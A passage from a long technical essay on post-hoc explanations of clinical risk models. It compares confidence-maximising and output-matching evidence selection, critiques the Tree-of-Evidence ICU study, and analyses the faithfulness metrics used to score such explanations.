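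A post-hoc explanation usually concerns the model instead, and this changes the problem. A trained network normally gives the same output each time it receives the same record, so its output follows from the record and the network's calculation with no element of chance. The 0.55 is the fact to explain. It is not the probability that the model will produce a particular output, so the dispute over high and low probabilities doesn't arise. The argument against the one-sided selection then runs as follows:

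1. The explanation is about what the model did with this record.
2. What the model did was to give a 55% risk of death.
3. Findings explain an output only if the model produces that output from them.
4. From lactate, blood pressure and age alone, the model produces 81.8%.
5. Therefore these three findings do not explain the output.

Step 1 holds even though the doctor cares about the patient and not the model, because the doctor is using the model as a source of reasons, and a selection that misrepresents the model's conclusion is a poor account of those reasons. The objection to step 2 is stronger. If the hospital acts only on the predicted class, it may matter only that the model predicted death, not the exact percentage.

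Step 3 proves too much. Taken strictly, it implies that even lactate, blood pressure and urine output, the closest set of three, don't explain the output, because they give 59.9%. That reading supports showing the whole calculation, as advocates of process faithfulness want. Defenders of output matching can relax the step to "approximately that output", but the result then depends on how the method fills in the hidden findings.

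Another part of *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* illustrates how much a few findings can explain with a copper rod that gets longer when it is heated and stretched at the same time. Either factor is enough to explain why the rod lengthened, but explaining why it lengthened by a certain amount requires both factors and a law for their joint effect. Hempel also calls an explanation partial when its facts support only a weaker claim than the one it is supposed to explain, and warns that such explanations often seem to explain more than they do.

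The same distinction applies to the invented patient. Suppose the doctor knows how the model works but not whether each hidden finding counts in full or not at all. For each fact, the table gives the smallest set of findings that guarantees it.

| Fact to explain | Smallest set that guarantees it |
|---|---|
| The risk is above the 11.9% baseline | Lactate |
| The model predicts death | Lactate, blood pressure, age |
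| The risk is 55% | All five findings |

Lactate alone is enough to explain the prediction of death because it outweighs the two reassuring findings combined. With the one-sided set of lactate, blood pressure and age, the model predicts death whatever the hidden findings contribute, but with the closest matching set, that prediction changes if normal consciousness is the only hidden finding that counts. The one-sided set therefore fully explains the predicted class but only partly explains the 55%.

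### Why death rather than survival

People who ask about a predicted class often have an alternative in mind. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, studies such contrastive questions ("Why this rather than that?"). He uses paresis again as an example. Untreated syphilis explains why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, provided that Jones didn't have untreated syphilis too. It has to be a cause in Smith's case with nothing corresponding to it in Jones's, but it doesn't have to make paresis likely.

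The right answer therefore depends on the comparison. Suppose the model predicts death for the invented patient and survival for another who differs only in having normal blood pressure. Only blood pressure explains the difference, because the two patients have the same lactate and age. Confidence maximisation would show all three findings, whichever patient the doctor was using for comparison.

It is harder to explain why the model predicted death rather than survival for one patient, because there is no second patient to compare. Lipton concedes that his account works smoothly only with two actual cases. But he suggests that when we ask about Smith and Jones, we often want to know only about Smith, and what would have been different if he had not developed paresis. We compare him with Jones because we cannot observe that directly.

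With a model, we can run the same record again with one finding hidden. For the invented patient, hiding any one of lactate, low blood pressure and age lowers the risk to 37.8% or less, which changes the prediction to survival. Hiding either reassuring finding raises the risk. Confidence maximisation selects exactly the findings that make the difference between predicted death and predicted survival, and this is the best support in the philosophical literature for showing them.

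That support has limits. The test works well in the example because the model was nearly undecided. For a patient at 99% risk (log-odds of about 4.6), hiding one finding with a contribution like those in the example would not change the predicted class, so no finding alone would make the difference. Lipton also leaves open what an explanation requires when several differences work against each other. If the second patient has normal blood pressure but also lacks the reassuring finding of normal consciousness, the model gives that patient a 47.5% risk and predicts survival. Low blood pressure explains why the model predicted death only for the first patient, but the difference in consciousness raises the second patient's risk, and it isn't obvious whether a good explanation should mention it.

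A contrastive question can also require the opposing evidence. A doctor who has noticed the patient's high lactate, low blood pressure and age may have expected a risk of about 82% and ask why the model gave only 55%. The answer is that the patient has normal consciousness and good urine output, the two findings that confidence maximisation leaves out. A contrastive explanation cites whatever separates the model's output from the alternative the reader has in mind, so a method that shows only supportive evidence can answer only some contrastive questions.

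### Total evidence and selected evidence

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave a more practical objection to one-sided evidence. The probability of a hypothesis depends on the evidence considered, and under the requirement of total evidence, anyone making a decision should use the probability given all the relevant evidence available. Salmon describes this as the right probability for setting fair betting odds or weighing the expected benefits of an action. A doctor who treats the invented patient as having an 82% risk when the record supports 55% violates this requirement.

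The requirement doesn't mean that the displayed findings must themselves give 55%, because it applies to the probability on which the doctor acts, and a screen that prints the model's 55% beside the findings already supplies that. A doctor who sees only the findings also has evidence in the fact that a particular method chose them. Someone who knows how the method works can discount the display, much as a judge discounts a prosecutor's choice of witnesses.

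An example shows how much a doctor may need to discount findings that were selected because they raise the risk. Suppose a record has five findings, each equally likely to raise or lower the risk, independently of the others. The doctor sees three, and all three raise the risk. If the method chose them at random, there is a 25% chance that both hidden findings lower the risk. If the method shows findings that raise the risk whenever it can, the doctor learns only that at least three of the five do so. That is true of 16 of the 32 possible patterns, and both hidden findings lower the risk in 10 of those 16, so the chance is 62.5%.

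The number of findings the method can choose from matters even more. With 20 findings instead of five, at least three would raise the risk in 99.98% of patients. A doctor shown three alarming findings would then learn almost nothing about how ill the patient was.

To make such a correction, a reader would have to know:

- the rule by which the method selects findings, including the class it favours;
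- how many findings it could choose from, and how many it was allowed to show;
- how often findings of that kind raise or lower the risk, and by how much;
- whether the hidden findings tend to occur together with the displayed ones.

Some selection rules make the correction easier. If a method shows the three findings that raise the invented patient's risk most, the weakest of them adds 0.7, so neither hidden finding can add more. The risk is then at most 94.8%, but it has no lower limit, because a hidden finding could subtract any amount. If the method instead shows the three largest contributions in either direction, the smallest has a size of 0.9, so each hidden finding contributes between −0.9 and +0.9, and the risk is between 13.0% and 84.6%.

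Printing the 55% spares the doctor these calculations, though how clinicians respond to such displays needs to be tested experimentally. It doesn't solve every problem with total evidence, because doctors also know things from outside the display. Suppose the doctor sees at the bedside that the patient is alert and lowers the 55%. The 55% already reflects normal consciousness, so subtracting another 0.9 from the log-odds would give 33.2%, which is far too low. Preventing this mistake requires telling the doctor that the model took consciousness into account, but neither the one-sided set nor the closest matching set includes consciousness.

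## How far the two criteria diverge on intensive-care data

For the invented patient, the most confident set of three findings gives an 81.8% risk of death, and the closest matching set gives 59.9%. Measuring how large the gap usually is requires real patients. Nnamdi and colleagues provide the most direct measurement with Tree-of-Evidence, a method they use to select hours of measurements and passages of radiology reports. They ran it on intensive-care records with and without a term that rewards matching the model's probability.

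### The patients, the model and the search

The main data set, MIMIC-IV, contains records from a hospital in Boston. Nnamdi and colleagues used 74,829 intensive-care stays with at least 24 hours of data and set aside 11,179 for testing. The main task was to predict death in hospital.

The model has one part for the hourly measurements and another for the text. The researchers trained both parts on complete records, then froze them and trained two small selector networks to score how informative each hour and each passage is to the frozen model. The model was therefore never trained on records with hidden hours, whose values are set to zero. Hase and colleagues showed that outputs on such unfamiliar inputs can be unreliable, so some of the errors below may come from the masking rather than the choice of evidence.

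For each patient, the search works as follows:

1. Start with every hour and every passage hidden.
2. Add each available unit in turn to each current set, run the model and score the result.
3. Keep the eight sets with the highest scores and return to step 2.
4. Stop when the best set meets two thresholds, both 0.9, or when the sets contain ten units.

This procedure is called a beam search. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) had already used one to optimise sufficiency and comprehensiveness directly. Tree-of-Evidence uses a different score:

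score = C + λS − μK

- C is the model's confidence, given only the visible units, in the class it predicts from the full record.
- S is 1 minus the fidelity error, so it equals 1 when the set reproduces the full-record probability exactly.
- K is the number of visible units.

The researchers set μ to 0.05 and λ, which controls how much matching counts, to 1. If λ were 0, the search would simply maximise confidence.

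The size term has less effect than it appears to. Each step adds exactly one unit to every set, so the sets compared are all the same size and the term lowers their scores equally. Only the stopping rule determines how many units the doctor sees.

### Removing the matching term

To test the score, Nnamdi and colleagues fixed the number of units at five and removed one term at a time. They report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived. On full records, the model's AUROC was 0.806. The table gives averages over five training runs.

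| Method of choosing five units | Fidelity error | AUROC | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full score | 0.040 | 0.800 | 0.111 |
| No matching term (λ = 0) | 0.080 | 0.774 | 0.137 |
| No size term (μ = 0) | 0.041 | 0.792 | 0.103 |
| Five highest selector scores, no search | 0.081 | 0.774 | 0.136 |

Without the matching term, the average distance from the model's own probability rises from 4 to 8 percentage points. The selected evidence also becomes slightly worse at separating patients who died from those who survived. But comprehensiveness improves, because the search picks the strongest support for the predicted class, and removing that support lowers confidence the most.

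The third row shows roughly how much these figures vary by chance. With the number of units fixed, removing the size term should change nothing, yet AUROC and comprehensiveness each differ by 0.009. Removing the matching term changes those two measures by only about three times as much. The change in fidelity error is about 80 times the chance difference, so it is by far the most reliable result in the table.

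The second and fourth rows are almost identical. Nnamdi and colleagues credit the search with halving the error compared with taking the highest selector scores, but their search also uses the matching term. A search without that term did no better than taking the highest scores, so the gain seems to come mainly from the matching term.

The average of 8 points probably understates the divergence for patients about whom the model is least certain, because a set can overstate 95% confidence by at most 5 points but 55% confidence by up to 45. Nnamdi and colleagues don't break the error down by the model's confidence or report how much of it is overstatement.

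### Comparison with SHAP and LIME

The researchers also selected units with SHAP and LIME, by taking those with the highest attributions.

| Units shown | Method | Fidelity error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LIME | 0.229 | 0.564 |
| 1 | SHAP | 0.123 | 0.764 |
| 1 | Tree-of-Evidence | 0.096 | 0.783 |
| 5 | LIME | 0.171 | 0.695 |
| 5 | SHAP | 0.039 | 0.801 |
| 5 | Tree-of-Evidence | 0.040 | 0.800 |
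| 10 | LIME | 0.126 | 0.743 |
| 10 | SHAP | 0.024 | 0.802 |
| 10 | Tree-of-Evidence | 0.035 | 0.803 |

LIME does worst throughout. SHAP has more error than Tree-of-Evidence with one unit, matches it with five and has about a third less error with ten. Tree-of-Evidence needs 24 units to reach an error of 0.025. Nnamdi and colleagues claim that Tree-of-Evidence has the best trade-off between fidelity and sufficiency for every number of units, but their figures support that claim only for very short explanations.

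SHAP does this well without searching over sets or aiming to match the output, possibly because it ranked the units by the absolute size of their contributions, though the researchers don't say whether it did. Such a ranking keeps strong evidence on both sides and hides only small contributions. For the invented patient, this ranking gives a fidelity error of 0.075, compared with 0.268 for the one-sided set.

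### Other data sets and the lack of replication

Across the four prediction tasks on MIMIC-IV, the fidelity error with five units was between 0.031 and 0.042. It was 0.124 on eICU, a collection of records from 208 American hospitals, and 0.106 on a non-medical task, finding faults in computer systems. The last two figures come from a single training run.

Nnamdi and colleagues emphasise that five units keep at least 98% of the full model's AUROC on every data set. On eICU, the AUROC fell only from 0.822 to 0.808, while the probabilities moved by 12 percentage points on average. This is possible because the AUROC depends only on how the patients are ranked. Adding 1.0 to every patient's log-odds would raise the invented patient's risk from 55% to 77% and leave the AUROC unchanged. A high AUROC on the selected evidence is therefore weak evidence that the display matches the model's prediction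 for an individual.

The radiology text also contributed little to the main result. The fidelity error on MIMIC-IV was 0.040 with both sources, 0.045 with only hourly measurements, and 0.343 with only the text. The ablation is therefore mostly evidence about choosing hours of vital signs and laboratory values.

As of October 2026, no independent team appears to have replicated the ablation, and Nnamdi and colleagues report it only for MIMIC-IV. Two earlier papers on predicting death in intensive care used tests that do not compare a matching objective with a maximising one. *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (2021) replaced the most important observations with each measurement's average over time and counted a larger shift in the prediction as better. *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (2024), which used 22,988 admissions, included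 a sufficiency score based on the average change in predicted probabilities.

### What the score does above the model's own confidence

A short calculation shows that the matching term only partly stops the search from merely maximising confidence and inflating the prediction. Nnamdi and colleagues, whose work does not include this calculation, write that the term does stop this.

Let c be the model's confidence on the full record and q its confidence on the visible units. With two classes, the fidelity error is the distance between q and c. Ignoring the size term, the score becomes:

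if q is below c: score = (1 + λ)q + λ(1 − c)

if q is above c: score = (1 − λ)q + λ(1 + c)

The score rises at a rate of 1 + λ up to the model's own confidence, because extra confidence also improves the match. Above that level, extra confidence worsens the match, so the rate is 1 − λ. At the published λ of 1, this rate is zero, so overstating the model's confidence does not change the score.

Take a patient whose full-record confidence is 0.861, and compare a set that reproduces it with a set that reaches 0.95.

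| λ | Score of the set at 0.861 | Score of the set at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.861 | 0.950 |
| 0.5 | 1.361 | 1.406 |
| 1 | 1.861 | 1.861 |
| 2 | 2.861 | 2.772 |

The inflated set scores higher for any λ below 1, and the matching set scores higher only when λ is above 1. The same holds for the invented patient. Lactate, blood pressure and age score 0.818 + 1 − 0.268 = 1.550, and replacing age with urine output gives 0.599 + 1 − 0.049 = 1.550. The published score is therefore the same for the set that confidence maximisation would choose and the set that output matching would choose.

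When no set reaches the model's full confidence, the versions with and without the matching term prefer the same set, the most confident one. They differ only when some set reaches or exceeds the full confidence. The version without the term then still prefers the most confident set, while the published version is indifferent among the sets that reach or exceed it, so rounding or candidate order decides. If the search always found the best set, the ablation's whole reduction in error, from 0.080 to 0.040, would come from no longer pushing confidence above the full level, and none of it from bringing an inflated confidence back down.

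A score that penalised overstatement might therefore reduce the error further. The researchers tried only λ = 0 and λ = 1, so their ablation compares confidence maximisation with a compromise rather than with pure output matching, where the gap is probably larger than 4 points. The flat part of the score may also explain why SHAP does better with ten units, since using additional units to correct an overstatement does not improve the score.

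### A stopping rule that demands 90%

The stopping rule is another difficulty because Nnamdi and colleagues don't define exactly what each of its two thresholds, τ_conf and τ_suff, tests. τ_conf is most naturally read as a minimum for C, which would mean the search can't stop until the model is at least 90% confident on the visible units.

Their Patient B has a predicted risk of death of 0.861. A set that reproduced this exactly would fail the 0.9 threshold, so the search could stop early only by finding a set that overstates the risk. If the other threshold requires S to be at least 0.9, meaning an error of at most 10 points, the rule divides patients into three groups:

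| Confidence on the full record | What can end the search early |
|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | A set that matches, or nearly matches |
| From 0.8 to just under 0.9 | Only a set that overstates the confidence |
| Below 0.8 | Nothing |

For Patient B, the search added eight hours of vital signs and reached 0.840 on the measure that Nnamdi and colleagues call sufficiency. If this measure is the model's confidence, the set was about 2 percentage points away from the full prediction. The search had succeeded by the standard of output matching, but it went on to add a radiology passage describing fluid in the lungs, and the value fell to 0.833. A second passage left the value unchanged, and the search ended at its limit of ten units.

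The combined score falls when the text is added, although the researchers say that it justified continuing the search to bring the text in. Their formula gives 0.840 + 0.979 − 0.40 = 1.419 with eight units, 1.355 with the first passage and 1.305 with the second. The search continued because it had not reached 0.9 and had to add something. The passage about fluid may well help a doctor understand the patient, but the search gives no reason to think that it explains the prediction. A rule that stopped once the fidelity error was below, say, 3 points would have shown Patient B's doctor at most eight units.

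Patient A is an easy case: the model gives a risk of 0.0005, and a single hour satisfies the thresholds with a sufficiency of 0.998. Nnamdi and colleagues describe that hour as showing "acute instability", which would be strange evidence for a prediction of survival. The model may already predict survival with great confidence when every hour is hidden, in which case almost any hour would meet the thresholds. Reporting the probability with every hour hidden would show whether this is the explanation.

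### Whether a failed search warns of a wrong prediction

Nnamdi and colleagues propose using a failed search as a warning. Among patients the model predicted would die, they compared how often the search ran to its limit for those who died and those who survived.

| | MIMIC-IV | eICU |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of death | 7.2% | 0.3% |
| False alarms | 30.2% | 7.3% |
| Ratio | 4.2 | 25.6 |

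They conclude that the search is more likely to fail when the model is wrong, and suggest setting aside the predictions for which it fails. On eICU, this would remove 7.3% of false alarms and 0.3% of correct predictions. The other 92.7% of false alarms would remain, each with a set of evidence that met the thresholds, so a doctor can't treat a successful search as a sign that the prediction is right.

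The stopping rule suggests a simpler explanation for the ratios. A search that requires 90% confidence will tend to fail when the model itself is less than 90% confident, and models are usually wrong more often when their confidence is low. Suppose a model is at least 90% confident in 90 of every 100 correct predictions of death and 60 of every 100 false alarms. If the search failed exactly when confidence was below 90%, it would fail for 10% of the correct predictions and 40% of the false alarms. The ratio would be 4, close to the reported 4.2, and the search would give the doctor no information beyond the printed probability.

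The search could still add information beyond the model's confidence. A model might be 95% confident because of small contributions from 20 different hours, so that no ten units alone produce confidence close to 95%. Such predictions might be less reliable than others at 95%. To find out, researchers could compare failure rates among patients with the same full-record confidence. They could also flag the same number of patients by low confidence alone and see whether this catches more errors than the search does. Nnamdi and colleagues report neither test.

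Research on detecting a classifier's mistakes gives reason to test the claim about intensive care against a baseline of plain model confidence. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared many ways of scoring how trustworthy a prediction is, and a score taken directly from the model's output probabilities did best overall. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found that no advanced method consistently beat the model's own confidence across data sets. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) examines whether signals that come from altering the input improve on confidence, and notes that elaborate alternatives have rarely outperformed simple confidence scores. The first two comparisons concern images, so they don't refute the claim about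 intensive care.

In a second experiment, Nnamdi and colleagues retrained the model with an artificial feature that was strongly correlated with death in the training data but useless in the test data. The search then needed 4.5 times as much evidence and succeeded for 46% of patients instead of 93%. But a model may also be less confident when a feature it relied on stops being predictive, and, as in the first experiment, the researchers don't report whether it was.

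### Measuring closeness in probability or log-odds

Output matching needs a measure of distance, and the choice of measure can change which set is closest. Suppose one set moves a patient's risk from 2% to 10%, and another moves a different patient's from 50% to 58%. Both errors are 0.08 in probability, but in log-odds they are 1.70 and 0.32, so the first is about five times as large. A doctor deciding who can safely leave intensive care might prefer log-odds, because a 10% risk is five times a 2% risk. A doctor who starts treatment above 20% would be less concerned, since neither error crosses that threshold.

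The scales can also disagree about a single patient. If the model is 90% confident on the full record, compare a set that gives 80% with one that gives 97%:

| Measure | Error at 80% | Error at 97% | Closer set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in probability | 0.10 | 0.07 | 97% |
| Difference in log-odds | 0.81 | 1.28 | 80% |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.037 | 0.053 | 80% |

Measuring distance in probability is therefore more forgiving of evidence that overstates a confident prediction than of evidence that understates it.

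Nnamdi and colleagues defend their choice of probability partly by arguing that most intensive-care patients have risks near 0 or 1, where large shifts in log-odds matter little. They base this on the fact that only 7% to 14% of patients have the outcomes in question. But those percentages are rates of actual outcomes, not the model's predictions, and this model's probabilities are poorly calibrated.

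They also ran the search with each measure. With five units, the fidelity error was 0.030 using probability and 0.054 using log-odds. With twelve, it was 0.014 and 0.051. This test favours probability because fidelity error is a difference in probability, which the probability-based search is designed to reduce. A fair comparison would also report the average error in log-odds. AUROC is a more neutral measure, and it differed only slightly (0.773 against 0.768 with five units).

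The size of the gap is still surprising. Log-odds rise whenever probability rises, so both measures rank sets on the same side of the target in the same order. They can disagree about two sets only when one overstates the prediction and the other understates it. The gap more likely comes from the weight of the matching term relative to C, which stays in probability in either case. Nnamdi and colleagues give no formula for the log-odds version, so its weight is unknown. Its results resemble those of the search without matching, with a higher fidelity error and higher comprehensiveness (0.131 against 0.097), as expected if the matching term had too little influence.

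The choice of scale also affects attribution methods. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) reports that explaining the same model's probability instead of its log-odds changed the order of the most important features. For methods that fill hidden units with many plausible values and average the results, the answer also depends on whether log-odds or probabilities are averaged. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives an example in which the log-odds are equally likely to be 0 or 4. Averaging the log-odds gives 2, a probability of 88%. Averaging the probabilities gives 74%, or log-odds of 1.05. A set could therefore match the full record under one convention and miss it by 14 percentage points under the other.

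### Patient 5 and the coma scores

Matching a model's output also means reproducing its mistakes. Nnamdi and colleagues asked a large language model to predict the outcome for some of the same patients and to pick the hours that supported its answer. For Patient 5, who died, the language model predicted a high risk and pointed to scores of 8 to 10 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which runs from 3 (deeply unconscious) to 15 (fully alert). The clinical model predicted a low risk. According to the researchers, Tree-of-Evidence showed that the clinical model had relied on stable breathing, with blood oxygen near 100%, and ignored the coma scores.

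They count this as a success for auditing, because the language model gave a medically sound argument that the clinical model had not used. A hospital that showed this argument next to the clinical model's prediction would hide a serious fault. The language model may still be useful as a second opinion, although it was slightly less accurate than Tree-of-Evidence in the wider comparison (61.9% against 65.5%).

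However, the selected evidence can't by itself show that the model ignored the coma scores. It lists eight whole hours without identifying which values within them mattered. Even with smaller units, the coma scores could be missing because they counted against the prediction of survival, just as the invented patient's normal consciousness is missing from the case for death. The model might have given the scores some weight but given more to the breathing, which favoured survival. Rerunning the model with only the coma scores changed would distinguish these possibilities, but Nnamdi and colleagues report no such test.

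## What the standard tests of faithfulness reward

When the intensive-care search no longer optimised for matching the model's probability, its fidelity error doubled but its comprehensiveness improved. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are the scores researchers most often use to judge whether an explanation is faithful, although DeYoung and colleagues proposed them only as an initial set. If these scores favour one criterion from the start, a good result on them can't show which criterion is better.

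### The invented patient's scores

The table compares the set that confidence maximisation chose for the invented patient with the set that output matching chose.

| | Lactate, blood pressure, age | Lactate, blood pressure, urine output |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with only the set visible | 0.818 | 0.599 |
| Risk with the set removed | 0.036 | 0.100 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | −0.268 | −0.049 |
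| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.514 | 0.450 |
| Fidelity error (lower is better) | 0.268 | 0.049 |

The maximising set wins on both standard scores, although its probability is more than five times as far from the model's 55%.

Hase and colleagues prefer a low sufficiency score because the retained features then account for more of the model's confidence. At a score of zero, the retained features already account for all of it, so this reasoning doesn't justify preferring a negative score, yet negative scores still count as better.

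Comprehensiveness favours the same set for a different reason. Removing lactate, blood pressure and age leaves only the two reassuring findings, so the risk falls as far as it can. Removing urine output instead of age also takes away some evidence against death, so the risk falls less. The score therefore penalises an explanation for including opposing evidence.

For a model that adds up contributions, the two scores always agree. If S is the sum of the contributions in the set, then for this patient:

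log-odds with only the set visible = −2.0 + S

log-odds with the set removed = 0.2 − S

A larger S improves both scores, so no other set of the same size can score better than the one that maximises confidence. In a model with interactions, the set that is best on one score may not be best on the other.

Researchers sometimes subtract sufficiency from comprehensiveness to get a single number. The confidence on the full input then cancels:

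comprehensiveness − sufficiency = confidence on the set − confidence with the set removed

The combined score is 0.782 for the maximising set and 0.499 for the matching set. Neither score would change if the model had given this patient a 99% risk on the full record and the same outputs on the partial records.

### Clipping the score or ignoring its sign

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) proposed an early revision of the benchmark's scores in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*. They found that very short or even empty explanations could have high sufficiency when the model already favoured a class with no input, as it did for online comments it labelled as containing no personal attack. They therefore rescaled both scores by the "null difference", the gap between the model's output on the full input and on an empty one. By the rescaled scores, the explanations for "no attack"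 were barely more informative than an empty input.

*Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) follows them in keeping sufficiency between 0 and 1, and reverses it so that higher is better:

clipped sufficiency = 1 − max(0, confidence on the full input − confidence on the set)

normalised sufficiency = (clipped sufficiency of the set − clipped sufficiency of an empty input) / (1 − clipped sufficiency of an empty input)

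*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) uses the same formulas and clips comprehensiveness at zero as well.

For the invented patient, lactate alone has a normalised sufficiency of 0.66, because it raises the predicted risk about two thirds of the way from the baseline's 11.9% to the full record's 55%. Both three-finding sets score 1, the maximum. Clipping removes the reward for overstating the risk but adds no penalty, so a display that suggests 81.8% still receives the maximum score. Comprehensiveness then breaks the tie in favour of the maximising set.

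Taking the absolute difference does penalise overstatement. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) uses absolute differences for both scores. Absolute sufficiency is the same quantity as the fidelity error, so the matching set scores better on it. Absolute comprehensiveness is still 0.514 and 0.450, so the two scores now favour different sets.

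The absolute version also changes how opposing evidence scores. Hiding the patient's normal consciousness and good urine output raises the predicted risk from 0.550 to 0.818. Ordinary comprehensiveness gives that pair −0.268, a bad score, while the absolute version gives it +0.268, a fairly good one. The absolute version suits a reader who wants to know what influenced the model, but not one who wants the evidence for the predicted class.

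A score based on absolute differences doesn't show the direction of an error. El Kacemi and colleagues trained a classifier on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, with and without a penalty meant to reduce bias. With the penalty, average sufficiency on the top 1% of words worsened from 0.129 to 0.160. These figures can't show whether the selected words made the model too confident or not confident enough.

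### Searching for the best score

Zhou and Shah, in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, ask why researchers design explanation methods and then score them, when they could search directly for the explanation with the best score. They used beam search to rank the words in film-review sentences so as to maximise comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. They averaged each score over every number of words shown, from none to all.

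| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 |
| Random ranking | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 |

The search was also slightly faster than LIME, at 4.4 seconds against 4.8.

The search might exploit peculiarities of the scores, so Zhou and Shah checked it with four other tests based on removing or adding words. The search did best on one, needing to remove 25.2% of the words to change the predicted class, compared with 28.1% for LIME. It was competitive on two others. Zhou and Shah judged the fourth test flawed because random rankings did best on it.

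They also built data sets in which they knew what the model had to use, by assigning labels at random and then inserting words or sentences that revealed the label. When only one class received an inserted sentence, the search ranked 92% of the inserted words at the top, against 84% for LIME. When both classes received one, the figures were 67% for the search and 72% for LIME. The best score on the standard tests therefore did not guarantee the best account of what the model used.

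Zhou and Shah point out that a test of a model's predictions relies on correct answers that the model has not seen. The standard tests of explanations have no such hidden answers, because they only query the model, which the explanation method can also do. Using the score from one of these tests to measure quality therefore amounts to defining what a good explanation is.

Neither the combined score nor fidelity error gives independent evidence for the criterion built into it. The full-input confidence cancels out of the combined score at every length, so anyone who adopts that score has already chosen strong one-sided support over a match with the prediction. Adopting fidelity error likewise presupposes output matching.

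### Limits that depend on the model

These scores have another weakness when used to compare explanations of different models. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) studies the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average change in a model's output as features are removed one by one. The result is comprehensiveness if the most important features are removed first, and a version of sufficiency if the least important are.

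Their simplest example has two linear models with four features. The contributions are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second, and both models output 1.0. Removing the features in the correct order, largest contribution first, lowers the first model's output by a cumulative 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For the second model the average is 0.90. Both rankings are correct, but the second scores better because that model depends mainly on one feature.

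The two invented clinical models show the same effect. Both give a 55% risk, but the highest comprehensiveness any three findings can reach is 0.514 for the first model and 0.441 for the second, which doesn't use blood pressure or consciousness. So a score of 0.44 is the best possible for the second model but not for the first.

The correction places each score between the lowest and highest values possible for that model and input:

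normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

Trying every order of removal gives the exact limits, and a beam search approximates them for longer texts. On short restaurant and business reviews, the average upper limit was about 0.3 for one language model and 0.8 for another, so a raw score of 0.25 could be nearly perfect for the first model but poor for the second.

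Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues tested twelve language models and eight attribution methods on five data sets. They used Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, to compare rankings before and after normalising the scores. The correlation was between 0.81 and 0.99 for rankings of attribution methods, but fell as low as 0.25 for rankings of models. They list eleven studies that compared raw scores across models, including one by Hase and colleagues. The change in model rankings weakens comparisons between the sizes of those scores for models trained with and without masked copies, but it doesn't affect whether a fragment raised or lowered a model's confidence.

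Normalising changes the scale for each model and input but keeps the order of any two explanations of the same prediction, so it doesn't make the scores any more neutral between the criteria. If we rescale comprehensiveness over the ten three-finding sets for the invented patient, the maximising set scores 1 and the matching set scores 0.90.

### Better scores from the same explanations

In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) raised the benchmark scores without improving any explanation. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it.

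They exploited the fact that a fragment of a review looks different from a whole review. For each combination of model and explanation method, they trained a detector to recognise whether an input was a complete text, the selected words for a particular class, or what remained after removing those words. A wrapper around the model then did the following:

- For a complete text, it returned the model's normal output.
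- For selected words, it gave their class a probability of 1.
- For the remaining words, it gave that class a probability of 0.

The detector sometimes made mistakes, but on film reviews the model's F1 score stayed at 92.4 out of 100. The explanations also stayed the same.

| Explanation of a film review | Comprehensiveness, before → after | Combined score, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.38 → 0.82 | 0.37 → 0.82 |
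| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 → 0.83 | 0.18 → 0.74 |
| Random words | 0.01 → 0.65 | −0.05 → 0.77 |

Random words with the wrapper scored far better than LIME did without it. On another data set of yes-or-no questions, LIME with the wrapper reached a combined score of 1, the highest possible.

Nobody would build such a wrapper by accident, but the experiment shows that these scores depend heavily on how a model treats fragments. Output matching can be manipulated too, because a wrapper that recognised selected findings could return the typical full-record confidence for that class. This would reduce the average fidelity error without giving the doctor any new information.

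### When the choice of evidence gives away the answer

Suppose a method explains a prediction of pneumonia or a cold by showing the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when it is not. Neither fact is about the lungs, but a reader who knows the rule can infer the diagnosis from which fact appears. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) uses this example to introduce encoding, where the choice of what to show conveys the prediction.

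Encoding matters for any criterion based on the output that the evidence produces. If the model that receives the evidence has learned the code, it could reproduce the original probability exactly from height alone.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, showed that some explanation methods learn such codes. L2X and INVASE train a selector network, which chooses features, together with a predictor network, which makes a prediction from them, so the predictor can learn what the selector's choices mean. Jethani and colleagues proved that a method of this kind that also penalises each selected feature needs at most one feature per case, provided that the input determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes.

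To detect encoding, they proposed EVAL-X, a separate network that evaluates the selected evidence. During its training, each feature independently has a 50% chance of being hidden, so the pattern of hidden features carries no information about the answer. Their explanation method, REAL-X, trains its predictor in the same way, so the predictor can't learn a code from the selector. The table shows accuracy on images of handwritten digits.

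| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X on the same pixels |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, showing one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4% is barely better than guessing, so L2X's single pixel was almost pure code.

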